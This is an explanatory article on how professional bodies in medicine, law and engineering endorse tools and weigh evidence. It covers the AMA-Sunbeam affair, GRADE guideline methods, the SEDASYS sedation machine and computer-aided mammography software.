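# How professional bodies decide to endorse AI systems and what evidence they require

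## Professional bodies and the forms an endorsement takes

A professional body is an organisation of practitioners that sets standards for an occupation. Medicine, law and engineering each have many, ranging from voluntary societies to bodies with legal power over who may practise. They have always told members which instruments and methods good practice allows. Over the past three decades, this guidance has come to cover computer systems that do part of the professional's own job, such as software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, cameras that diagnose eye disease before a doctor sees the image, and programs that sort documents for a lawsuit or draft the brief. A body endorses a tool when it formally tells its members or the public that using that kind of tool is acceptable or advisable.

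An endorsement can change what practitioners do even when it isn't binding. A hospital may check the relevant specialty society's view of a device before buying it, and a doctor facing a lawsuit can cite published guidance in their defence. Insurers also consult this guidance when deciding what to pay for. But "endorsement" covers acts of very different weight, and the evidence behind them ranges from years of randomised trials to no testing at all.

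### What each body can compel

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, and membership is voluntary. Its *2025 AMA Annual Report* puts membership above 300,000. Its policy is set by the House of Delegates, an assembly of doctors and medical students that the AMA's *HOD Reference Manual* describes as a democratic forum. The AMA also publishes a code of ethics, and its *AMA Code of Medical Ethics Guidebook* presents the principles behind the code as standards of conduct, not laws. A doctor who breaks them can lose AMA membership but keep practising, because state medical boards, which are government agencies, issue licences. Specialty societies such as the American College of Radiology can also expel members but not revoke their licences.

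The American Bar Association is also voluntary, but its work has wider effect. It writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, and the highest courts of nearly all the states have adopted some version of them. The association's text therefore often binds lawyers whom it has no power to discipline.

In most states, lawyers must belong to the state bar to practise. Some of these compulsory bars, such as California's, also investigate and prosecute misconduct, though the state supreme court has the final decision. In other states, bar membership is voluntary and a separate agency of the court handles discipline. Even a bar with disciplinary power usually issues ethics opinions to advise lawyers how it interprets their duties. Ignoring an opinion on AI is not in itself a violation; a prosecutor would have to prove that the lawyer breached an underlying duty, such as competence or confidentiality.

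Engineering splits the functions in much the way medicine does. Voluntary societies publish codes of ethics, while state boards license engineers and enforce the rule of responsible charge, which requires engineers to directly control and personally supervise the work they sign and seal. Engineers also rely heavily on standards bodies, which write technical specifications. Compliance with these standards is voluntary until a legislature, a purchaser or an insurer requires it, as most American states have done with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

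### From a permission to a seal

The mildest form of endorsement is an ethics opinion that permits use. A committee, usually at a bar association, is asked whether a lawyer may, for example, put a client's papers into a chatbot, and answers that the rules allow it if the lawyer meets certain duties. The committee finds only that using the tool is not misconduct and leaves the lawyer to check whether the tool works.

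In a position statement, a society takes a view on whether members should use something, or on what conditions. The authors may cite a good deal of research, but they follow no fixed method for weighing it, so readers often cannot tell how much of the conclusion came from the studies. A graded guideline recommendation is meant to solve this problem. A panel reviews the evidence by a stated procedure and publishes two ratings with its advice, one for how much it trusts the evidence and one for how strongly it recommends the action.

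The American College of Radiology publishes formal guidance, called practice parameters, on how to carry out a service. The college assumes that members will offer the service and covers topics such as staff qualifications, equipment and quality control. For accreditation, the college also examines a site's work and certifies that the site meets the requirements. Federal law requires every mammography facility in the United States to be accredited by an approved body, and the college is the main one.

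A billing code may change practice more than any guideline, though few doctors would call it an endorsement. The American Medical Association (AMA) owns Current Procedural Terminology, the set of codes American doctors use to bill for their services, and an AMA panel decides what enters it. For a permanent code, the panel looks for wide use and published evidence of clinical benefit, and it expects devices to have any clearance the law requires. Newer techniques can get a temporary code under less strict criteria. A code doesn't oblige insurers to pay, but a service without one is hard to bill for, and few clinics will keep providing a service at their own expense.

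A product seal is the strongest form of endorsement because it attaches the body's name to one company's product. The other forms concern a kind of tool or a way of working and leave the choice of brand to the buyer.

Clearance by a regulator is separate from all of these forms of endorsement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. The most common route requires the company to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, often without a trial showing that patients do better. The FDA does not tell doctors whether to use the devices it clears, so a professional society may advise against a device that is legal to sell. A society's endorsement also cannot make it legal to sell an uncleared device. In law, by contrast, no American agency tests software before lawyers can buy it, so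 a bar association's opinion may be the only outside judgement a lawyer has to go on.

These forms are listed roughly in order of how far the body commits itself and how directly it affects practice, but a stronger form does not necessarily rest on stronger evidence. In 1997, the AMA gave the strongest form of endorsement with the least evidence to support it, to its detriment.

### The Sunbeam affair

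In August of that year the AMA signed an exclusive five-year contract with Sunbeam, a maker of household appliances. According to Time's contemporary report, *The AMA Seal of Approval*, the association's seal would appear on blood-pressure monitors, heating pads and other home health products, and the association would receive a share of the sales. MPA Media's *Chainsaw vs. Sawbones*, an account from the chiropractic trade press, describes mock-up packaging on which the two organisations offered "products specially designed for healthier living", with Sunbeam's logo above the words and the AMA's seal below.

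The AMA stood to receive millions of dollars in royalties and had no plans to test the products, according to Newton in the Associated Press report *Doctors Vote To Ban Ama Endorsements*. In Time's *AMA May Kill Endorsement Deal*, critics argued that endorsing products without examining them was meaningless and that the deal would harm the association. Many of the angriest critics were AMA members.

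About a week after the announcement, the AMA backed out. The Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam* quoted the association's statement, which called the decision to approve the pact "an error" and apologised for creating public doubt about its motives. The AMA now wanted only to put health leaflets in the boxes, with Sunbeam paying to produce them, and to offer other manufacturers the same. Sunbeam insisted on the contract. CNN's *Sunbeam sues AMA* (1997) reported that the company sued in federal court in Chicago on 8 September, seeking $20 million.

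The AMA and Sunbeam settled in the summer of 1998, three months before the trial date. California Healthline's *AMA*, a digest of newspaper reports, puts the settlement at $7.9 million for Sunbeam's damages and $2 million for its expenses, including legal fees. The AMA had run an operating loss of $1.7 million the year before. Newton reports that the contract had apparently gone through without the approval of the board of trustees, that the association had dismissed three executives over it, and that the executive vice president had resigned after accepting part of the blame.

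In October 1997 the AMA adopted interim guidelines that barred endorsement of health products unless the board approved, according to PR News' *AMA Learns Tough Lesson, Treads Carefully Into Corporate Relationships*. In December the House of Delegates banned the endorsement of any product the AMA does not itself produce. Twelve principles on corporate dealings followed, and the delegates approved a revised version in 2002 that still applies. The American Medical Association's *Informational Reports (A-26)* (2026) describe how the AMA now applies the principles. A team of senior managers reviews proposed uses of the name and logo, and a committee of the board must also approve any externally funded activity aimed at the public. The AMA approved 105 activities through this process in 2025. More than half were conferences and other events, and seven were licensing or business arrangements. The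 review does not cover licensing of the billing codes.

It is less clear how much the affair changed other bodies. The American Heart Association had launched and scrapped a more ambitious endorsement plan some years earlier, according to Time. The Australian Medical Association's policy allows some endorsements but excludes therapeutic goods, a legal category that includes medicines and medical devices. Paid seals survived where bodies examine the products they approve. For example, the American Dental Association charges manufacturers for its seal on toothpaste and similar goods, but first requires data on safety and effectiveness. The American Medical Association gave up lending its name for a share of sales, and later influenced AI tools through policy, ethics guidance and billing codes.

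### What a test of a diagnostic tool measures

Testing a blood-pressure monitor is fairly simple because testers can compare its readings with those of a more accurate instrument. Software that looks for disease can make two kinds of error, and researchers report a number for each. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

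Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 50 of them have. With a sensitivity of 90%, the test flags 45 of the 50 and misses five. With a specificity of 90%, it correctly clears 855 of the 950 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 95. Of the 140 people who test positive, only 45, about one in three, are ill. Healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones in any screening programme, so even a small error rate among them leads to a lot of needless follow-up.

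Suppose that doctors working alone found 40 of the 50 cases and that software raises the count to 45. The extra five patients may not be better off, because some may have had a slow disease that would never have troubled them and others may have been beyond help. The number of cases found is a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters, just as researchers count polyps removed from the bowel in place of cancers prevented. Researchers use surrogates because they can count polyps the same day, while cancers take years to appear and a trial needs many thousands of people to detect a difference. Much of the disagreement over medical AI is about how much a panel is willing to infer from a surrogate about the outcome that matters.

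### How a guideline panel reaches its advice

Most panels that face this problem use GRADE, a method for rating the certainty of medical evidence and the strength of recommendations. An informal group of researchers began work on it in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations now use or endorse it.

A panel begins by defining its question in the four parts listed in *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025): population, intervention, comparison and outcome. The wording can change the answer. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial that assigned more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden to be invited to colonoscopy or not. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about two cases per 1,000 people over ten years. Many of those invited never came, and an analysis that used the Norwegian participants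 to estimate the effect on people who did attend put the reduction at 45%, or about six cases per 1,000. A health ministry planning a programme needs to know the effect of inviting people, while a patient deciding whether to attend needs to know the effect of attending.

Reviewers then search for all the relevant studies, using a method they set out in advance. For each important outcome, including harms, they rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Reviewers lower it if the trials were prone to bias, the results are imprecise or contradict one another, or unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished.

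Certainty also falls for what GRADE users call indirectness, a mismatch between the question and the studies, and evidence for AI tools tends to be rated down for this reason. Guyatt and colleagues worry most about surrogate outcomes. They would lower certainty by one or two levels, depending on how likely it is that a change in the surrogate brings a change in the outcome it stands for. In kidney disease, for instance, blood calcium and phosphate are so loosely linked to fractures that using them as surrogates lowers certainty by two levels, while bone density, which is more closely linked, may lower it by only one. Similar problems arise when technology changes. Panels writing guidelines on glucose monitors for diabetes have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete models and keeping them at a lower rating. That choice is harder with software, since a maker can revise a program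 before the trial of the previous version is published.

The panel next decides whether to recommend for or against, and how strongly. It makes a strong recommendation when it believes that all or almost all informed people would make the same choice. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) gives folate in pregnancy as the model case, because it is cheap, has no proven adverse effects, and prevents a catastrophic birth defect. A weak recommendation, which many panels prefer to call conditional, is one that most informed people would accept but a substantial number would decline. The paper's example is chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer, because some women judge the small gain in survival not worth the suffering.

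"Weak" describes the balance of reasons for and against a recommendation, not the quality of the evidence, though the two are connected. Guyatt (2025) says in *Core GRADE 7* that panels should generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. Andrews and colleagues hold that health authorities can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations and judge hospitals by whether they follow it, but that a weak one should not normally be used to measure quality. A weak recommendation in favour of an AI tool therefore gives a hospital some justification for buying it, but gives an insurer very little basis for requiring it. If a tool is promising but has little evidence behind it and appreciable cost or harm, a panel may also recommend using it only in research.

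Panels that weigh the same evidence can still reach opposite recommendations. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels in one guideline project that used the same trial comparing clopidogrel with aspirin, two drugs that help prevent blood clots. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the panel on diseased leg arteries recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding a large expense for a small benefit. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, given that each panel stated its values openly. Recommendations on AI in colonoscopy later split in a similar way.

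If values can affect the result, it matters who sits on the panel and who pays them. In 2011 the AMA's delegates adopted a policy that guidelines should be free of direct financial support from interested parties (Gallegos, 2011, *Ethics essential in writing practice guidelines, AMA house decides*). The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose cancer guidelines are the most widely used in the United States, limits what individual panellists may accept. Since 2015 they may take no more than $20,000 a year from any one company and $50,000 from all companies together, according to *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest*. Consulting and speaking fees count towards these limits, but research funding does not, although it is a large part of what ties academic doctors to manufacturers.

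Finally the panel votes, and each guideline sets its own threshold. The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain settled disputed judgements by a 60% vote. The *Japanese Society for Cancer of the Colon and Rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2020* gave voters five options (a strong or weak recommendation for or against, or no grade) and set the threshold at 70% agreement on one of them. Patient and family representatives voted alongside the doctors. Under the *Protocol for a clinical practice guideline on acupuncture*, an option that wins more than half the votes determines both the direction and strength of the recommendation. If no option does, more than 70% of votes on one side of neutral produces a weak recommendation. The same split of opinion could therefore produce a recommendation under one set of rules and lead to another round of voting under a different set.

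### Professions competing for work

Conflict-of-interest rules of this kind cover payments from companies. They do much less to address the income and standing that specialists get from the work under review. A panel on bowel screening almost has to include people who perform colonoscopies for a living, and a guideline that gives part of their work to an AI system, or to lower-paid staff using one, affects them even if they have no ties to a company.

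The sociologist Andrew Abbott made this interest the centre of a general theory in *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier scholars had mostly studied professions one at a time, following each as it acquired schools, licences and a code of ethics. Abbott argued that they should study the link between an occupation and its work, which he called jurisdiction, meaning a recognised claim to control a certain kind of task. Several occupations usually want the same tasks, so one profession's gain tends to be another's loss. The professions therefore form a system in which a disturbance to one spreads to its neighbours, and new technology is one of the main sources of disturbance.

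Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (reasoning about it when the right course is not obvious) and treatment (acting on it). Inference best protects a profession's jurisdiction. If a task becomes so routine that the practitioner can go straight from diagnosis to treatment, outsiders will ask why it needs an expensive professional, and it becomes easy to hand to a less trained worker or a machine. A profession defends its jurisdiction with abstract knowledge, which lets it redefine the problem, show that the routine version misses something, or move on to new tasks.

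Professions claim control over work before the law, before the public and in the workplace, often with different results in each. In a busy hospital, for example, nurses may do things that the law reserves for doctors. Contests over work can also end in compromise. One occupation may do the work under another's supervision, the two may divide it, or the loser may keep only a right to advise.

Abbott was not writing about present-day AI, but his account leads to fairly definite predictions about how a profession will respond to a machine that can do part of its work. The profession would accept a machine that speeds up a routine step and leaves the professional in charge of the result, though it would insist on the word "assist". It would resist a machine that lets someone else do the job without the professional, and would frame its objections in terms of safety and training because legislators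 and the public will listen to those concerns. Occupations that stand to pick up the work would be more impressed by the same machine. A profession that cannot keep a machine out would try to supervise it by writing the rules for its use and reserving the final signature for its own members.

The theory is hard to test from public statements alone, because a society that opposes a new device will say much the same thing whether it is guarding its income or the device is unsafe. An objection can also be self-interested and still be correct, since doctors who have spent years managing the rare disasters of a procedure know things about it that a short trial will miss. The two motives can be distinguished only when a well-tested machine would take work away from the profession judging it, or a poorly tested one would bring work in, because the evidence and the profession's interests then favor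 different decisions.

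## Anesthesiologists and the automated sedation machine

SEDASYS was a machine that gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, designed it for a doctor and nurse to run without an anesthesia professional. It followed fixed dosing rules and was much simpler than today's AI systems, but it threatened lucrative work for anesthesiologists.

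Gastroenterologists, who perform most of these examinations, had long sedated patients with midazolam and an opioid, which a nurse can inject under their direction. Many came to prefer propofol because it wears off much faster. But the dose that makes a patient drowsy is close to the dose that stops them breathing properly, and no drug reverses propofol's effects. The drug's label therefore warned that only people trained in general anesthesia and not involved in the procedure should give it. For most gastroenterologists, using propofol meant bringing in an anesthesiologist or a nurse anesthetist.

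The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the specialty's main professional body in the United States, had defended this restriction for years. In 2004 it issued a joint statement with the nurse anesthetists' association, quoted in the River Cities' Reader, taking the same position as the label. When the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA to remove the warning, three anesthesiologists testified for keeping it. One of them ran a company that supplied anesthesia services, according to the ASA's *ASA testifies before FDA on safe use of propofol* (2005). The FDA rejected the petition in August 2010. The society's *FDA upholds ASA stance on safe use of propofol* (2010) reports that the agency also judged that the risks justified the extra cost of an anesthesiologist.

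### How SEDASYS controlled the drug

The machine tracked the patient's blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide. It also checked alertness by sounding a prompt and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in reply. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician chose a rate, and the machine calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. Staff had to wait three minutes between increases, and the patient's responses limited how large an increase could be. If the patient was briefly uncomfortable, staff could press a button to give a small extra dose, at most once every 90 seconds.

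If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine sounded an alarm, paused the propofol and resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered. If oxygen fell to 85% or the patient stopped breathing, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also gave more oxygen as the patient's level dropped. It left low blood pressure and abnormal heart rates to the clinician, since propofol was often not the cause. Staff could still give an extra dose during a low-oxygen alarm, although the machine displayed a warning. The machine could not open a blocked airway or breathe for the patient.

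### What the trial measured

In 2007 Ethicon tested SEDASYS in a randomised trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites. The control group received midazolam and an opioid. In both groups a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction, and the staff knew which method they were using.

The main outcome combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. A patient who stayed at 85% for 20 seconds would score about 100 (five percentage points times 20 seconds). Among colonoscopy patients, the average score was 17.8 with SEDASYS and 98.8 with the older drugs. Oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of SEDASYS patients and 15% of the control group. In upper endoscopy, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. SEDASYS patients recovered in about three minutes,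 roughly half the time the others took.

The machine's advantage remained when analysts excluded the two of eight sites that accounted for about four-fifths of the oxygen shortfall in the colonoscopy control group. Poor sedation at those sites might have exaggerated the advantage in the full results. The advantage also remained when they excluded control patients who had received more midazolam in one dose than the label recommends.

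The results on depth of sedation were worse for Ethicon. Twelve SEDASYS patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five in the control group. According to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about the company's later appeal, five SEDASYS patients and one control patient reached general anesthesia. Ethicon replied that the five episodes were brief and that none of those patients stopped breathing or ran short of oxygen.

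None of the 496 patients in the SEDASYS group had a serious adverse event, but with a group that small, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 165. The emergencies that anesthesiologists fear are much rarer than that. The FDA later required a study of 7,430 patients, enough to show with 99% confidence that an anesthesia professional would have to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000.

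### Refusal, appeal and approval

An FDA advisory panel met in May 2009 to consider the application. The ASA raised its concerns at the meeting and in a letter to the agency. Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists them as a lack of safety data, the limits of the machine's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions. All ten members wanted one person on the team to do nothing but watch the machine and the patient's airway. They liked the extra monitoring but had doubts about the trial, including its few sites, unstandardised control group and surrogate outcome.

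The FDA doesn't have to follow its panels, and in February 2010 it refused approval. Its device centre considered the cases of deep sedation a serious warning sign, and Ethicon had not tested whether its training prepared nurses to deal with them. The ASA publicly supported the refusal. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved the machine that May.

Ethicon appealed to the FDA commissioner, which only one other company had done in 20 years, according to FDAnews' *Hamburg Agrees to Hear Appeal of Rejection of Ethicon Device*. Much of the dispute was about the control group. The device centre wanted a comparison with propofol given by someone trained in general anesthesia, as the drug's label advised. Ethicon argued that midazolam and an opioid were the right comparison because SEDASYS would replace them.

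Each side was right about some of the patients. Ethicon had run the right trial for people who would otherwise have received midazolam from a nurse, and the machine had done well in it. But the trial gave little indication of whether the machine was as safe as an anesthesiologist. Most of the promised savings depended on using the machine in place of anesthesiologists, since replacing midazolam would not remove an anesthesiologist's fee.

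Ethicon and the FDA settled before a hearing set for December 2011. Ethicon dropped its appeal and the FDA reopened the application, according to *Ethicon Endo-Surgery reaches settlement with FDA over propofol device* in Becker's ASC Review. The FDA approved the machine on 3 May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. The approval allowed sedation no deeper than "moderate" on the ASA's scale, at which the patient still responds to speech or a light touch. The person running the machine needed special training and could have no other job during the procedure. An anesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available.

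Ethicon could have had this last requirement lifted through two follow-up studies. One was the study of 7,430 patients, in which a second rescue by an anesthesia professional would have counted as failure. The other would have tested how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the requirement in place.

### The society's guidance and the specialty's interests

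After the FDA approved SEDASYS, the ASA stopped trying to keep it out and began working on how hospitals should use it, much as Abbott's theory of jurisdiction would predict. It set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned talks with Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and the follow-up studies, according to Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*. At its annual meeting that October, it held a session to help directors of anesthesia services fit the machine into a hospital's single standard of care for sedation. In 2014 it issued guidance for those directors and for practising anesthesiologists. But it did not endorse the system, as Ready (2015) noted in *Automation and Anesthesia*.

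Individual anesthesiologists were more divided. One, Randy Hickle, came up with the idea for the machine, and another, Steven Shafer of Stanford, chaired the panel that advised Ethicon on developing it. A smaller society of specialists in anesthetic drugs designed the training course that helped win approval.

The safety case against the machine was serious. Stopping the infusion does not remove the propofol already in a patient's blood, so someone may have to hold the airway open or ventilate the patient until it wears off. A nurse who rarely sees such an emergency has little chance to practise. Karen Sibert, an anesthesiologist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, told Ready that SEDASYS would work fine for routine cases but worried about complications with nobody in the room to handle them. "There's a fine line between breathing and not breathing," she said. FDA reviewers with no anesthesia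 income to protect had much the same worry after reading the trial data, so the ASA's objections are hard to dismiss as a pretext. But the older drugs, which gastroenterologists could use without an anesthesiologist in the building, left more patients short of oxygen than SEDASYS did.

The income at stake was large too. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at $2,000 per procedure with an anesthesiologist and $150 to $200 with the machine. Figures like the $2,000 one often reflect what providers charge, and insurers may pay much less. A RAND study described by Ready found that the share of these procedures using anesthesia services rose from about 14% to 30% between 2003 and 2009. More than two-thirds of the services went to low-risk patients, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. Ethicon paid for the study, and the findings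 supported the company's case for its machine.

Anesthesiologists earned a median salary of $277,000 and had lobbied against SEDASYS, according to a Washington Post story summarised in the New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015). Low-risk patients were the safest candidates for the machine and made up most of the anesthesia business in endoscopy. A rule that kept a specialist close to every patient therefore protected anesthesiologists' income as well as patients' safety.

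### Why hospitals did not buy it

SEDASYS reached its first American hospitals in autumn 2014, and Ethicon announced its withdrawal in March 2016. Only a handful of facilities had adopted it by then, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Ethicon said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products. Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business earlier that year. A 2015 recall probably hurt sales too. Disinfectants not listed in the instructions had been damaging the plastic of the control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

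Several accounts blame anesthesiologists for the failure of SEDASYS. *Case study*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, attributes the failure to a lack of demand and cites the ASA's opposition. Experience at Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital that adopted the machine early, suggests that local specialists could block it. Otto Lin, who directed quality at the hospital's digestive disease institute, told Ready he doubted the hospital could have adopted the machine against its anesthesiologists' wishes. The anesthesiologists agreed because there were too few of them to meet demand, and they kept the high-risk cases. But this is only one hospital, and by the time sales began, the ASA was advising its members on how to use the machine.

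The label was a more direct obstacle. It required an anesthesia professional on site whenever SEDASYS was used, and a clinic that had one could often ask that person to give the propofol instead. The requirement therefore removed much of the saving that was supposed to attract buyers.

Many doctors also wanted deeper sedation than SEDASYS offered. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, write that it satisfied neither patients nor providers because it was limited to moderate sedation. They add that it could lower the dose automatically but not raise it, and that its dosing schedule was too slow for busy endoscopy units. In Ethicon's early studies the average procedure took less than seven minutes, so a three-minute first dose was a noticeable delay. *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy* gives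 an idea of the sedation doctors were used to. Of 119 colonoscopy patients whose brain activity was monitored while they received propofol in ordinary practice, 118 reached a level consistent with general anesthesia. Patients in Ethicon's trial were satisfied with lighter sedation, but the trial had no deep-sedation group.

Ethicon, not the FDA, set this limit by applying only for minimal to moderate sedation. Letting a nurse operate a machine that sedated patients more deeply would have been even harder to justify.

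Finally, the buyer did not necessarily get the savings. Virginia Mason absorbed Ethicon's fee of about $50 per case, while patients and insurers avoided a separate anesthesia bill. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had warned before the launch that new clinical and administrative demands might even raise costs.

The label and the light sedation explain the failure best, because they would have put off even a hospital whose anesthesiologists had no objection to the machine. The weak financial incentive probably made matters worse. Professional opposition may have mattered more before the launch, when the ASA was defending the propofol warning and urging the FDA to refuse approval, although the agency based its refusal on the trial data. These causes are hard to weigh more precisely without evidence from the hospitals that decided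 against buying the machine.

The follow-up studies might have settled whether trained nurses could use the machine safely without an anesthesia professional nearby, but the FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated.

### The society's position in 2025 and 2026

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) does not appear to have issued a policy specifically on automated sedation in 2025 or 2026. Its standing statement on propofol still stresses monitoring and having ventilation and resuscitation equipment immediately available. *Message from the 2025 ASA President* (2025) lists anesthesiologist-led care among the priorities the society is carrying into 2026. Some in the field do support automation. *The Future of Anesthesia*, published in October 2025 by the separate Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, predicts that AI development around surgery will include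 closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment in response to the patient's measurements. Even in 2015, some of the anesthesiologists Ready interviewed welcomed such systems for their own practice, with a specialist close by to take over.

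## Radiologists and mammogram-reading software

Radiologists have worked with two generations of software for reading mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen healthy women for cancer. American clinics adopted the first generation in the 2000s, before anyone knew whether it helped, and large studies later found little or no benefit. The second generation uses deep learning and did well in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women.

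Both generations of the software entered screening systems that differed between Europe and the United States. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram and settle disagreements by discussion or a third opinion. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a 2008 trial report, describes this as standard practice in at least 12 European countries. Several studies found that the second reader raised the number of cancers detected by 4 to 14%. Most American practices use one reader. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a researcher named Gromet said that most of them could not add a second because of cost and staffing. American radiologists therefore had good reason to want a cheap second reader.

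### Marks on a film

The first programs did computer-aided detection (CAD). A clinic scanned the film into a computer, and the program marked spots that resembled cancer, especially clusters of tiny calcium deposits. The radiologist was supposed to read the film alone first, then check the marks and decide whether any needed follow-up. The FDA approved the first such product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998.

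Much of the early support for computer-aided detection (CAD) came from laboratory tests on selected mammograms, which measured how often the program marked a known cancer. Real screening is harder because so few women have the disease. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) considered the most optimistic case, in which CAD finds one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. To get that benefit, a radiologist would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones. The laboratory tests did not measure whether a busy radiologist would pick out the correct mark.

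### Medicare pays first

In autumn 2000 the American College of Radiology (ACR) objected to a proposal in Congress to raise Medicare payments for new mammography technology. Its board chair, Harvey Neiman, wrote to the House that the measure could let "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decide what was medically appropriate. Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* reported that the measure's supporters included the Susan G. Komen breast cancer charity and, by one manufacturer's account, two makers of digital mammography machines.

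Many clinics were losing money on mammography, and the college also wanted higher payments for all of it. One of its lobbyists worried that the funds for new technology might come out of the existing pool, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. Congress still passed the measure that December. It included an extra $15 for each film that a clinic digitised and analysed with CAD, when ImageChecker was the only approved product.

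Medicare began paying for computer-aided detection (CAD) on 1 April 2001, according to *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memo from HCFA, the agency that then ran the programme. The American Medical Association gave CAD a permanent billing code in January 2002. By March 2003 the fee was $19.13 per examination, of which $3.31 was for the radiologist's interpretation, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). The rest covered equipment and running costs, so most of the fee went to whoever owned the machine.

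Among Medicare patients aged 68 to 89, the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*, a report on research led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. Fenton's group noted that manufacturers had lobbied for the payment and that Congress had closed its own technology assessment office in 1995. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) found from billing records that by 2008 CAD was used in 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, including 81% of those in private offices and 70% of those in hospitals.

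### Two studies of ordinary practice

In April 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of what happened at facilities that adopted the software. They had data on 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced ImageChecker during those years, so the researchers could compare those seven before and after the change, and could also compare them with the 36 that never used it.

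After the seven facilities adopted CAD, they recalled 13.2% of women for further tests, up from 10.1%, and performed about 20% more biopsies. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. More of these cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer fell slightly, though chance could explain the drop. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found.

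The finding on false alarms was solid because it rested on more than 31,000 mammograms read with CAD. The finding on missed cancers was much weaker because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

Radiologists mostly rejected the study. In a statement that May, the ACR (2007) argued that newer versions of the software might perform better and that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD. The college concluded that it seemed "unwarranted to consider abandoning this potentially valuable tool". It also overstated the findings by citing a statistically significant increase in DCIS detection. DCIS's share of all cancers had risen significantly, by a narrow margin, but its detection rate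 had not.

Other critics raised more technical objections in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* (2007). Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago doubted the comparison of overall accuracy, which pooled clinics with very different patients and staff. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, said the study "was set up to fail". Critics also complained that the study's radiologists had not had enough time to get used to the software. Carl D'Orsi, vice chair of the college's breast imaging commission, defended the value of finding DCIS. He had co-authored the study and disclosed in it that he was a paid adviser to R2 and owned part of the company.

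College officials accepted that some radiologists were misusing CAD. D'Orsi had heard of colleagues who looked at the marks first instead of reading the film themselves. Fenton suspected that others were dismissing their own concerns about spots the software had not marked. Fenton saw this misuse as a reason to trust the study, because patients are affected by how radiologists actually use a tool, even when that differs from the instructions.

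ODS Companies, an insurer in Portland, Oregon, decided to stop paying for CAD because of the study. It reversed the decision after reviewing the literature, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*.

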